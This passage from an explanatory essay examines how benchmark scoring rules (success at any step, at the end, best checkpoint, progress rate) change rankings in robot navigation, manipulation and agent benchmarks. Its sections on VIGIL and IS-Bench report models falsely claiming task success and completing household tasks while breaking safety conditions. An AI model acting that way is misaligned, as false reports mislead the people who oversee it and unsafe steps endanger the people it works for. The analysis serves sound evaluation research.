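| DUET, Room-to-Room | 72% | 81% | 32% |
| NavQ, REVERIE | 53.22% | 60.47% | 15% |
| NavQ, SOON | 39.09% | 58.79% | 32% |
| Panoramic system, real robot | 51% | 67% | 33% |
| Single-camera system, real robot | 22% | 27% | 6% |
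| VLN-BERT before further training, VLNVerse | 3.4% | 42.3% | 40% |
| VLN-BERT after further training, VLNVerse | 25.7% | 29.7% | 5% |

The student-forcing agent of 2017 passed the goal in about the same share of its failures as the random agent. Better stopping would have helped it little, because it rarely got near the goal. By contrast, poor stopping accounted for up to a third of DUET's remaining failures, which explains why Zhao and colleagues thought the problem worth solving separately.

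VLN-BERT shows how this diagnosis can mislead. Before further training, it passed the goal in 40% of its failures, the highest share in the table. But it also walked 26.2 metres on average, compared with 4.28 metres after ten rounds of training. Many of its oracle successes may have come from walking farther.

A longer route gives the agent more places in which a goal would count. On open floor, the area within 3 metres of a straight path of length *L* metres is π × 3² + 6*L* square metres, which is 54 for a path of 4.28 metres and 185 for one of 26.2 metres. Walls and turns reduce both areas.

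Ranking versions of VLN-BERT by oracle success rate would have put the version trained for one round first and the version with the highest success rate last. After one round of training, the success rate had risen from 3.4% to 11.1% and the oracle success rate from 42.3% to 53.3%. After ten rounds, the success rate was 25.7%, but the oracle success rate had fallen to 29.7%.

As in building, the right headline score depends on who decides when to stop. The oracle success rate can suit a search robot whose operator watches live video and can halt it, but a household robot that fetches things without supervision should be judged by its success rate.

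An oracle success rate used for diagnosis should be reported with the average path length, and preferably with the result of a random agent that walks equally far. The random agent in Room-to-Room, which stopped after five moves, is a reasonable comparison for a 10-metre route, but it would greatly underestimate how often an agent passes the goal by chance on a 54-metre route.

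## Robot manipulation: success at any step or at the end

In robot manipulation, an arm or hand moves objects, for example by lifting a can, opening a drawer or pushing a block onto a target. Most of these tasks have a yes-or-no goal, so the evaluator has to choose between any-step success and end success. Navigation researchers often publish both measures. Several widely used manipulation benchmarks count success at any step, while others count only the final state.

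### Benchmarks that count any step

Meta-World is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or pressing a button. After each timestep, the simulator sets a success flag to 1 if the robot has accomplished the task and to 0 otherwise. According to Meta-World's *Evaluation* page, an agent succeeds if the flag is 1 at any point, "not just at the end of the episode". In the sample code, an episode ends at the first success or after 500 timesteps.

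Ending an episode at the first success saves computing time but loses information about what would have happened next. If a robot would have knocked the window shut two seconds after opening it, the recording stops too early to show this, so nobody can work out how often the window would have stayed open.

ManiSkill, another collection of simulated tasks, avoids this problem. Its standard evaluation runs every episode to its full length and records both "success_once" and "success_at_end". However, its *Setup* guide to learning from demonstrations (recordings of a person or program doing the task, which the robot learns to imitate) advises users that "success_once" is generally the only metric that matters and the one that research using ManiSkill typically reports. Its guide to reinforcement learning lists both measures without this advice.

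The sample code in both guides picks random actions until the user replaces one line with their own agent. Running it unchanged gives a random agent's score under both rules, the baseline that the IGLU contests never published.

LeRobot, a software library for robot learning, applies the same scoring rule to all its benchmarks. Each simulator has to report after every timestep whether the robot has succeeded, and an episode counts as a success if the robot succeeds at any timestep. LeRobot also averages the highest reward from each episode.

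*SOLE-R1* counts brief successes in its simulated tests, but its criteria for a real arm vary by task. Touching a strawberry, lifting a can off the table, or opening or closing a drawer counts at any point in the episode. Pushing a can towards a cube counts only if the can "ends up within 1 cm of the cube". The paper's general definition counts success at any timestep, so the pushing criterion is either an exception or loosely worded.

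Luck has a limited effect in that evaluation because the robot's actions contain no added randomness during testing and an episode on the real arm has only 20 timesteps, compared with 500 in Meta-World. But the main result is that robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of 40 tasks, and it isn't known how many of those tasks would still reach that rate if success were measured only at the end of each episode.

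*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues this practice. Its robots have to handle a different object or follow a different order than in training, and the simulator records a success when the conditions hold during execution. This rule has a weakness when several objects are on the table, because a robot that picks up each in turn will eventually pick up the right one.

Li and colleagues therefore also record the robot's first choice, the first candidate object it moves by at least 5 cm, so that a later lucky grasp can't improve the score. They replayed each starting scene several times and asked for a different object each time. Ten trained agents chose correctly every time in only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, while an agent choosing at random would be expected to do so in 16%.

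### End success on the TriFinger robot

TriFinger is a real robot whose three arms surround a small arena and handle a 6.5 cm cube. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) used success at the end as their main measure for two tasks. In the first, the robot has 15 seconds to push the cube to a target position on the ground. In the second, it has 30 seconds to lift the cube to a target position in the air and turn it to a target orientation.

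The cube's position may be off by up to 2 cm in both tasks, and its orientation by up to 22 degrees in the lifting task. The robot acts 50 times per second, so an episode has 750 or 1,500 timesteps. Gürtler and colleagues define four measures:

- Momentary success means that the cube is at the goal at one particular timestep.
- Transient success means that it is there at one or more timesteps of the episode. This is any-step success.
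- Mean momentary success is the share of timesteps at which the cube is at the goal.
- Success, without a further label, means that the cube is at the goal when the episode ends.

They consider momentary success a weak measure because reaching the goal briefly is much easier than staying there. A pushed cube is much more likely to slide through the goal by accident than to come to rest in it. Holding a lifted cube steady is hard because the robot's estimate of the cube's position is noisy and updates only ten times per second.

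They still report transient success because the benchmark is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded episodes. The agent can still learn how to reach the goal from a recording in which the robot gets there and then drops the cube.

The robot has no stop action and its observations don't include the time remaining, so the only reliable way to succeed is to bring the cube to the goal and keep it there. The reward encourages this because the robot collects it at every timestep. In the pushing task, the reward is 1 when the cube is exactly at the goal and about 0.92 when it is 2 cm away.

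### The same episodes under both rules

Gürtler and colleagues published both measures for the episodes in their training data, which fall into three groups. The expert episodes come from their best agents. The mixed episodes come from agents saved at many stages of training. The third group is half expert episodes and half episodes from a weaker agent with random noise added to its actions.

| Task | Recorded episodes | End success | Any-step success | Timesteps at the goal |
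|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated | Expert | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Push, simulated | Mixed | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Push, simulated | Weak and expert | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Push, real | Expert | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Push, real | Mixed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Push, real | Weak and expert | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Lift, simulated | Expert | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Lift, simulated | Mixed | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
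| Lift, simulated | Weak and expert | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Lift, real | Expert | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Lift, real | Mixed | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Lift, real | Weak and expert | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

In simulation, the scoring rule changes which of two groups ranks higher in both the pushing and lifting tasks. The mixed group has a higher end success rate than the weak-and-expert group, 0.76 to 0.53 for pushing and 0.68 to 0.50 for lifting, but its any-step success rate is 0.09 lower in both tasks. Each group contains at least 2,400 episodes, so the standard error of each difference is below 0.015 and chance can't explain the reversals.

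On the real robot, the weak-and-expert group leads at pushing under both scoring rules, and the two groups are too close to separate at lifting, so changing the rule never clearly reverses the ranking.

The choice of rule can also reverse the conclusion about whether a simulated skill carries over to a real robot. The pushing expert did better on the real robot than in simulation when success at any step counted (0.98 to 0.95), but worse when only success at the end counted (0.92 to 0.95).

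The weak agent's scores explain the reversals. Gürtler and colleagues don't list them, but they do list the scores of the expert half of the group. If the whole group scores *w* and the expert half scores *e*, the weak half must score 2*w* − *e*. For simulated lifting, the expert half has an end success of 0.88 and an any-step success of 0.98, so the weak half has an end success of 2 × 0.50 − 0.88 = 0.12 and an any-step success of 2 × 0.93 − 0.98 = 0.88. Rounding in the published figures could shift these results by about 0.015.

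| Weak agent with noise | End success | Any-step success | Timesteps at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Lift, simulated | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Push, real | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Lift, real | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

In simulated lifting, the expert beat the weak agent by 76 percentage points when success was measured at the end of the episode, but by only 10 when success at any step counted. In 86% of the episodes where the weak agent reached the goal, it later lost it.

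These results resemble the earlier model of an agent with many independent chances. The weak agent's cube was at the goal in about a tenth of all timesteps and in about a tenth of final states, but most simulated episodes had at least one such timestep. With *p* = 0.10, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* gives 0.78 when *n* is about 14. The 750 timesteps of a simulated pushing episode were therefore equivalent to about 14 independent chances, and the 1,500 timesteps of a simulated lifting episode to about 20.

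Gürtler and colleagues made the weak agent erratic on purpose, so it isn't a typical benchmark entry. The reversals are also between groups of recordings that mix several agents, not between two rival methods. They show that a reversal can happen in actual results, but not how often it happens in published rankings.

Gürtler and colleagues report end success and total reward for the agents that learned from these recordings. The best agent trained on the real lifting expert's episodes succeeded 57% of the time. Gürtler and colleagues conclude that the data have unused potential, because 87% of the recorded episodes reached the goal at some point. Any-step success is a reasonable diagnostic here, but 20 points of the 30-point gap come from episodes in which the expert itself reached the goal and then lost it. Learning to match the expert would therefore close only a third of the gap.

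### Push-T: the same name, different scores

In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped target on a flat surface. The score is based on how much of the target the block covers. The task is popular because the block turns as it slides, so the robot has to keep correcting the block's position with small pushes from different sides.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) scored the simulated and real versions of Push-T differently in *Diffusion Policy*. *Diffusion Policy* trains a robot to produce a short sequence of moves by gradually refining random noise. In simulation, an episode's score is the highest coverage at any timestep. For a real robot arm, they measured the overlap at the last step, and they list this as one of three changes that made the real task harder.

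The *Diffusion Policy* code is consistent with this description. According to its README, the evaluation log contains an entry named "sim_max_reward" for each simulated episode.

LeRobot follows the rule used in simulation and scores each episode by its best timestep. LeRobot's *Model Card for Diffusion Policy / PushT* reports results over 500 episodes for an agent that LeRobot trained with Diffusion Policy. The highest overlap in each episode averaged 0.955, and the overlap reached 95% at some point in 65.4% of episodes. A comparable agent trained with the original code scored 0.957 and 64.2%. These results are not meaningfully different, since each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

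The two numbers together show how close the failures came. The successful episodes can't have averaged more than 1, so the highest overlap in the unsuccessful ones averaged at least

(0.955 − 0.654 × 1) / 0.346 = 0.87

Most of these agents' failures were therefore probably near misses at their best moment. How the block lay at the end isn't known.

A LeRobot example script, *2 evaluate pretrained policy*, ends an episode automatically once the robot reaches the success state, much as IGLU ends one when the result is good enough. The best-timestep and final-state rules can therefore give different overlap scores only in episodes that never reached 95%.

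The project page for *Diffusion Policy* describes a real-world task in which the robot has to end the episode itself. After pushing the block into place, it moves its tip to a marked end zone, which works like a stop action. One comparison method, IBC, left the block too early in 6 of 20 trials, and another, LSTM-GMM, got stuck near it in 8 of 20.

| Agent on the real Push-T task | Final overlap | Success | Average duration |
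|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.84 | 100% | 20.3 s |
| Diffusion Policy, best version | 0.80 | 95% | 22.9 s |
| Diffusion Policy, transformer version | 0.53 | 65% | 57.5 s |
| LSTM-GMM, better success rate of two versions | 0.24 | 20% | 47.3 s |
| IBC, better overlap of two versions | 0.19 | 0% | 41.6 s |

Episodes were limited to 600 steps at 10 steps per second, or 60 seconds. The transformer version averaged 57.5 seconds, so it probably ran out of time before reaching the end zone in most of its trials. It still succeeded in 65% of its trials, because success depended only on where the block lay at the end. This is end success without a requirement to stop, like the ordinary success rate in navigation.

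The overlap in this table is intersection over union, which is stricter than coverage. If the block and the target have equal areas and the block covers a share *c* of the target, intersection over union is *c*/(2 − *c*). An overlap of 0.84 then corresponds to a coverage of about 0.91, so the average human demonstration would have fallen short of LeRobot's 95% threshold. Chi and colleagues set their own threshold at the lowest overlap among the demonstrations, so every demonstration counted as a success.

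Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, scored simulated Push-T by the share of the target that the block covered in the final state. They had an AI model repeatedly rewrite the robot's control program. Starting from a program that scored 0, their method produced programs with an average final coverage of 0.768. They reported 0.620 for a version of the search guided by a fixed set of scoring rules.

LeRobot's 0.955 and JET's 0.768 aren't comparable, because LeRobot's score is an average of maximums and JET's is an average of final states. Teng and colleagues also started the block further from the target and changed how it moves. To compare Push-T scores from two papers, readers need to know which timestep each paper used, and the benchmark's name doesn't indicate that.

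### The best saved version of an agent

Chi and colleagues' simulated results include a second maximum, which is easy to confuse with the first. They saved a version of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 50 passes through the training data, and reported the best checkpoint's score next to the average score of the last ten.

Taking the maximum over checkpoints means choosing the version of the agent with the highest average score over many episodes. This is legitimate in a way that scoring an episode at its best timestep isn't, because a user can install the best version of an agent but can't make an episode end at its best moment.

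Choosing the best checkpoint and scoring it on the same test episodes biases the score upward. The agents that learned from positions instead of images trained for 4,500 rounds, so each had 90 checkpoints. In one group of tasks, a programming error reduced the test to 22 starting positions for each of three training runs, or 66 episodes per checkpoint. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, and the highest of 90 independent results would be around 65%.

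Some of Chi and colleagues' results show how much this choice can matter. The demonstrations for the Transport task, which needs two robot arms, came from people of varying skill.

| Task | Agent | Best checkpoint | Average of last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Diffusion Policy, convolutional version | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Push-T | Diffusion Policy, transformer version | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Push-T | IBC | 0.90 | 0.84 |
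| Transport | Diffusion Policy, transformer version | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Transport | LSTM-GMM | 0.62 | 0.20 |

On Push-T, the transformer version beats IBC when scored by best checkpoint but loses to it when scored by the average. On Transport, two agents have the same best score, but their averages differ by 15 points. Luck isn't the only cause of these differences, because an agent can also get worse late in training. That lowers the method's average, even though a user could have kept the good early version.

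Chi and colleagues reported results from the best checkpoint to match the papers that introduced these tests. They also point out that finding the best checkpoint for a real robot means testing many of them on hardware. An evaluator can keep the benefit of selecting a checkpoint and remove the bias by choosing it on one set of episodes and scoring it on another.

The code's README contains a possible example of the bias. The name of a saved Push-T agent includes a score of 0.969, but the evaluation log printed below it gives 0.915. A drop like this is expected when someone picks a high score and reruns the test, though a change in settings could also explain it.

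In simulated Push-T, the program averages the highest coverage from each episode, and the researchers then pick the checkpoint with the highest average. Averaging the last ten checkpoints instead avoids selecting the best checkpoint but still uses the highest coverage from each episode.

### Lifting an object and placing it

The general argument for any-step success is that doing a task and stopping are separate skills. In manipulation, the way researchers train and run robots provides further reasons. Many agents have no stop action and keep moving until time runs out. Agents that learn from demonstrations may never have seen what to do after reaching the goal, because the recordings often end there. Many simulators also stop at the first success, which leaves no later steps to score.

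The point about simulators is the weakest of the three. It explains why the practice is convenient, but a researcher can let the episode continue, as ManiSkill does. The lack of a stop action isn't decisive either. TriFinger's pushing expert had no stop action but had learned to keep the cube at the goal, so it still finished 92% of its real-robot episodes with the cube there.

The point about demonstrations is stronger. If two methods learn from the same demonstrations, and these end when the robot lifts the cube, end success partly measures behaviour that neither method had a chance to learn. Any-step success then better measures how well each method learned what the demonstrations contained. For someone who wants to use the robot, though, dropping the cube is a failure whatever the cause. The researcher could fix this problem by adding a few seconds to each demonstration in which the robot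 holds still.

How much weight these arguments deserve depends on the task. Suppose a lifting task requires a cube to be at least 10 cm above the table, and a placing task requires a can to stand within 2 cm of a mark.

| What the robot does | Any-step success | End success |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the cube and holds it | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts the cube and carefully puts it down again | 1 | 0 |
| Lifts the cube and drops it | 1 | 0 |
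| Flicks the cube into the air | 1 | 0 |
| Puts the can on the mark and lets go | 1 | 1 |
| Puts the can on the mark and later knocks it away | 1 | 0 |
| Slides the can across the mark without stopping | 1 | 0 |

The robot that carefully puts the cube down is the strongest argument for any-step success. It can clearly lift the cube, and it fails when only the final state counts because nobody told it to keep holding. But any-step success gives the same credit for flicking the cube into the air. A cube that rises 5 cm above the required height stays above it for about 0.2 seconds, which is 10 timesteps at TriFinger's rate of 50 per second.

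The defence of counting success at any step is much weaker for placing. A can standing on the mark stays there if the robot leaves it alone. If the robot accidentally slides the can across the mark, scoring only the end would rarely count that as a success. At 20 cm per second, the can crosses the 4 cm zone in 0.2 seconds. If this happens once at a random moment in a 15-second episode, the chance that the episode ends during the crossing is about 1.3%.

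The TriFinger results fit this distinction. Pushing is like placing because the cube normally stays where the robot leaves it. The real expert's any-step success exceeded its end success by only 6 points for pushing but by 20 points for lifting. For the weak agent with added noise, the gap was about 35 points in both tasks. A large gap is therefore a sign of erratic behaviour in a placing task, but in a lifting task even a capable robot can have one because its grip may fail.

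Reducing vibration wasn't enough to close the gap between success at any step and success at the end for lifting. Gürtler and colleagues also trained an expert whose actions were smoothed over time, and it dropped the cube less often. It reached the goal in 82% of real episodes and still held it at the end in 64%, compared with 87% and 67% for the ordinary expert. Both agents lost the goal in a little over a fifth of the episodes where they had reached it.

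An evaluator who wants to credit brief but deliberate success can change the goal condition. For lifting, it could require the cube to stay up for one second, or 50 timesteps in a row. For placing, it could require the can to stand still with the gripper open. These conditions exclude the flick and the slide even if success at any timestep counts, and an agent without a stop action can still meet them. A robot that holds the cube for one second and then drops it would still succeed, as would one that places the can correctly and later knocks it over.

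## What scoring only the final state gets wrong

Final-state scoring avoids rewarding lucky moments by ignoring everything before the last timestep, including some things that matter. The final state can be correct even if the agent did no work, caused harm along the way, or finished without detecting that it had succeeded. A good builder can also score poorly because time ran out at a bad moment.

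### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and can change a database, for example of flight bookings. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contain a required piece of text.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that does nothing and returns immediately. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks passed by an agent based on the language model GPT-4o.

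Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, so the correct final database is unchanged. Many of these tasks also don't require the agent to say anything specific, so an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that checks and refuses.

IGLU handled idle agents by scoring only changes to the starting world. That can't work here because the correct number of changes is zero, which makes the F1 formula 0/0.

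The idle agent's lead over GPT-4o is partly real. If both scores refer to the same tasks, the GPT-4o agent must have failed at least 3% of the airline tasks by changing a database it should have left alone. Doing nothing would have served the airline better in those cases. The idle agent fails all of the other 62% of tasks, but GPT-4o could have solved anywhere from none to 56% of them (35/62), given its overall score of 35%.

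Repeating the test doesn't expose the idle agent either. It does the same thing each time, so it still scores 38% if a task counts only when the agent passes every attempt. A less consistent agent loses points under that rule.

Requiring text in the agent's messages helps only if the text is hard to produce without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the whole database, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

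A better fix is to require evidence that the agent handled the request. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, separately checks the database, the information the agent conveyed and the actions it had to take. An evaluator could use an action check to require that the agent look up the booking before refusing. But *Divergent Paths* (2026), which uses τ²-Bench, defines success by the final database and the required communications, so an agent that does nothing would still pass any task that requires neither a database change nor a message.

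*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's database comparison as a rigorous criterion that captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the correct sequence of actions. The idle agent's 38% score contradicts this. The comparison gives the same result every time, but it can't show how the database reached its final state.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This wouldn't fix the 38%, but readers would know that a score of 35% is no evidence of skill.

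### Running out of time during a repair

Suppose an agent has built a wall of ten blocks, and one block at the back is the wrong colour. To reach it, the agent has to remove four correct blocks and put them back afterwards. The table shows how F1 changes during the repair.

| State of the wall | *m* | *b* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block has the wrong colour | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Four good blocks removed | 5 | 6 | 0.63 |
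| Wrong block removed | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Right block placed | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Four good blocks put back | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The repair takes ten block changes. If each takes five timesteps, including walking, the agent needs 50 timesteps. If it starts with only 20 left, time runs out just after it removes the four good blocks. Under final-state scoring it gets 0.63, although the wall would have scored 0.90 before the repair.

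With a stop action, the agent can keep the 0.90 by ending the episode before it starts the repair. If the repair succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the wall at its worst point, attempting it gives an expected score of *p* + 0.625(1 − *p*). This is higher than 0.90 only if *p* is above 0.73.

To decide well whether to repair the wall, the agent has to know how good the wall is, how long the repair will take and how much time is left. The evaluator can help by showing the agent a countdown, which IGLU's 2022 agents didn't have.

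With the stop action, agents can also fail by stopping too early, as the agents in IGLU's live games sometimes did.

Even with a clock, final-state scoring can discourage useful repairs. An agent that always tries the repair and finishes it 60% of the time would average 0.85, which is lower than the score of an agent that always leaves the wrong block in place. This is reasonable if the person who wants the wall has a deadline. If the limit exists only to save computing time, the score partly measures the limit. The evaluator should then allow more time, or at least report how many episodes the limit cut off.

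### Harm that the final state hides

A household robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be dirty. If the robot puts the apple down and then wipes the plate, the final state is an apple on a clean plate. A check of only the final state would count this as safe, although the apple has touched the dirt.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen et al., 2025) uses this example to argue for checking safety during the episode. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. Each risk has a safety condition and a risky step that triggers the check. About a quarter of the conditions must hold before the risky step. For example, the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it. The rest require the robot to act afterwards, such as by turning off the stove after using it.

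An episode counts as a success if the robot completes the task, and as a safe success if it also meets every triggered condition. The table shows results for four models given a general reminder to consider hazards. The last two columns give the share of triggered conditions that each model met.

| Model | Success | Safe success | Conditions before a risky step | Conditions after a risky step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
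| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% | 33.8% | 21.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |

GPT-4o has the highest success rate of the four but is tied for the lowest rate of safe success. More than half of its successes involved at least one safety violation.

A better final-state check would have caught some of these violations. For example, the evaluator could catch a stove left on at the end by adding "the stove is off" to the goal. Conditions that had to hold before a risky step are harder to check at the end. GPT-4o met 61.5% of all triggered conditions, which implies that about 31% of triggered conditions were of this kind and that failures to meet them made up about two thirds of its violations. The same calculation gives about three quarters for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

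These shares are upper limits on what scoring only the final state misses, because some failures are still visible at the end, such as the dirt left when a robot never wipes the plate. Lu and colleagues don't report how many episodes were unsafe earlier but looked safe at the end.

Scoring only task success could also lead a developer to the wrong decision. When Lu and colleagues instructed the models to identify risks before planning, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%, while its rate of safe success stayed at 33.8%. The net loss was entirely in unsafe successes, but a developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the instruction had badly hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by 3.8 points, while its rate of safe success rose by 10 points.

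The share of conditions met can't replace task success, because an agent that does very little triggers very few conditions and can score well by meeting those few. When Lu and colleagues told the models exactly which conditions to meet, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the triggered conditions that had to hold before a risky step, but it completed only 1.8% of the tasks. The published percentages are consistent with just one such condition having been triggered. Safe success doesn't have this problem, because an idle robot doesn't complete the task.

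Like any-step success, a safety condition depends on more than the last timestep, but it can only turn a success into a failure, and one bad timestep can be enough. A longer episode gives an erratic agent more chances to break the condition, so this rule doesn't restore the advantage that the agent had under best-timestep scoring.

The evaluator still has to decide which intermediate states are harmful. Scaffolding temporarily lowers F1 but does no harm, whereas an owner would want to know if a robot had demolished a garden wall and rebuilt it. The evaluator can only penalize the harmful states they thought to list.

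### A correct world and a wrong report

An agent may complete a task without detecting that it has done so. *Done, But Not Sure*, by Chen and colleagues, therefore introduces a test, VIGIL, with two scores. *W* counts episodes that end with the goal met, and *B* counts only those that also end with a correct report.

A report gives more information than a stop action does. Depending on the task, the agent has to report success or failure, or the state of an object, such as "open" or "off". A program compares the report with the simulator's hidden record.

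This matters most in the 125 episodes where the agent only has to report the state of an object already in view. Nothing in the world has to change, so an idle agent that keeps looking at the object would get nearly full marks on *W*. That alone would give it an overall *W* of about 12.5%. Kimi-VL-A3B has an overall *W* of 17.3%, and 11.9 of those points come from these episodes. RoboBrain2.5-4B scores 94.4% on *W* in these episodes but 0% on *B*, because it reports only success or failure and never the object's state.

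*B* therefore removes the credit an agent could get for doing nothing, but it doesn't penalise false reports. The table gives the share of all episodes in which each model's report didn't match the world.

| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
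| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

The difference between *W* and *B* is only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but this doesn't indicate good judgement, because the model made a false report in more than two thirds of its episodes. The difference is small partly because the model seldom reached the goal, so it had few successes to misreport.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. They point out that a model may have misjudged the situation or may report success as a default way to end the episode, but they can't distinguish the two with their data.

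*B* gives agents a reason to claim success whenever they end an episode of an ordinary task. If the goal has a 10% chance of being met, claiming success earns 0.1 points on average. Admitting failure earns 0 even when it is honest, because *B* requires the goal to hold. An evaluator could correct this by subtracting a point for each false claim, so that claiming success would raise the average score only if the chance was above 50%. Publishing the rate of false reports next to *B* is simpler and lets readers decide how much weight to give it.

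In one of VIGIL's eight groups of tasks, even *W* depends partly on earlier states. The agent has to turn or walk until a hidden object comes into view, and the condition then stays true for the rest of the episode. An agent could turn in a full circle, fail to notice the object, claim success and still get credit on both scores. Checking whether the object is in view when the agent reports would prevent this.

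Other studies that use the benchmark can also leave out *B*. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for reusing experience from past tasks on two groups of VIGIL tasks and measured success with *W*. Four of the five researchers also worked on VIGIL. *W* suits a study of whether agents can complete tasks, but the results can't show whether the agents knew when they had finished.

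### When credit for progress brings the bias back

Final-state success gives an agent that completes three of four steps the same score as one that never starts. If most agents fail, nearly all score close to zero, and a researcher can't tell which are improving.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, addressed this with a progress rate. If *f*(*s*, *g*) measures how well state *s* matches goal *g* on a scale from 0 to 1, the progress rate after timestep *t* is

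*r*(*t*) = max{*f*(*s*(0), *g*), …, *f*(*s*(*t*), *g*)}

When states are hard to compare directly, *f* is the share of subgoals the state satisfies. One household task, putting a clean egg in the microwave, has four subgoals: open the fridge, take an egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that opens the fridge raises its progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

This formula is best-timestep scoring with another name. Progress can never fall, even if the agent goes on to undo it.

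Ma and colleagues compared progress and success on nine kinds of tasks, including household chores, games, websites and office tools. These are the averages for some of the models:

| Model | Progress rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 47.9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 30.0% | 7.6% |
| CodeLlama-13b | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 24.6% | 3.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 18.9% | 2.1% |

Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b have almost equal success rates but differ by 5.7 points on progress. The larger of the two CodeLlama models ranks above the smaller on progress but below it on success. Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often fails to issue the "finish" action in tasks with tools, and they think the progress rate reflects its overall ability better. This is the familiar argument that working and stopping are separate skills, but a user still gets fewer finished tasks from the larger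 model.

On the shopping website, the models' progress rates differ little. GPT-4 reaches 76.5% and Lemur-70b 71.8%, but their success rates are 39.0% and 11.6%. A random agent's score would show how much of this progress is easy to make, but the main results don't include one.

To validate the measure, four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 episodes for each of eight kinds of tasks. Their ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 for every kind. The episodes all came from three fairly capable models, so this is good evidence that the measure works for such agents, but it doesn't test whether people would give a random agent the same credit for progress it made by accident and then lost.

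*RoboCasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) limits this kind of luck by counting a stage of a task only if the robot has completed any prerequisite stages. Each of its nine simulated kitchen tasks has several stages and requires the robot to remember something it can no longer see. The stage completion rate is the average success rate over all the stages.

Requiring stages to be completed in order reduces the credit a random agent gets by chance. Suppose a task has three stages, and a random agent has an independent 30% chance of hitting each one at some point in an episode. If the order doesn't matter, its stage completion rate is 0.30. If each stage depends on the one before, the three rates are at most 0.30, 0.09 and 0.027, and their average is at most 0.14. Most of that credit comes from the first stage, so the first stage should be hard to complete by accident.

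In the task HeatAndInspect, the robot has to turn on a stove, inspect drawers while a pan heats, and then return to turn the stove off. Three of the five agents turned on the stove in every episode and the other two did in 98% of them, but none ever completed the task. One agent, ACT, has a stage completion rate of 0.25, of which 0.20 comes from turning on the stove. It never completed either of the two activities, so it presumably left the stove on. An idle robot would get a lower score, 0, even though it would leave the kitchen safer.

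The score also depends on how the evaluator divides a task into stages. In PutBackCup, the robot has to wipe a stain, put down the cleaning tool and return a cup to its old place. ACT never returned the cup but has a stage completion rate of 0.48. Each of the five agents has the same rate for wiping the stain as for putting down the tool, so the second stage adds no information and gives cleaning twice the weight of returning the cup. Merging the first two stages would lower ACT's score to 0.36.

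Stage records are much more useful than final success rates for finding out why an agent fails. In TempReport, the robot fills a cup with hot or cold water, puts it down and later reports the temperature. The agent π0.5 put the cup down in 54% of episodes and finished the task in 22%, so it succeeded in 41% of the episodes that reached the last stage. Chen, Ye and colleagues' memory system raised this to 90%. The final success rates alone, 22% and 86%, would not have shown how much of the improvement came from better recall.

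*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses physical conditions in the simulator to determine whether an episode succeeds, and the record of stages and events to help explain failures.

Giving credit for progress therefore brings back the original bias if an agent can make progress by accident and undo it without losing credit, and the evaluator ranks agents by the resulting score. The problem is much smaller when progress can't be undone. For example, an agent that has read a fact in a database still knows it several steps later if its memory works.

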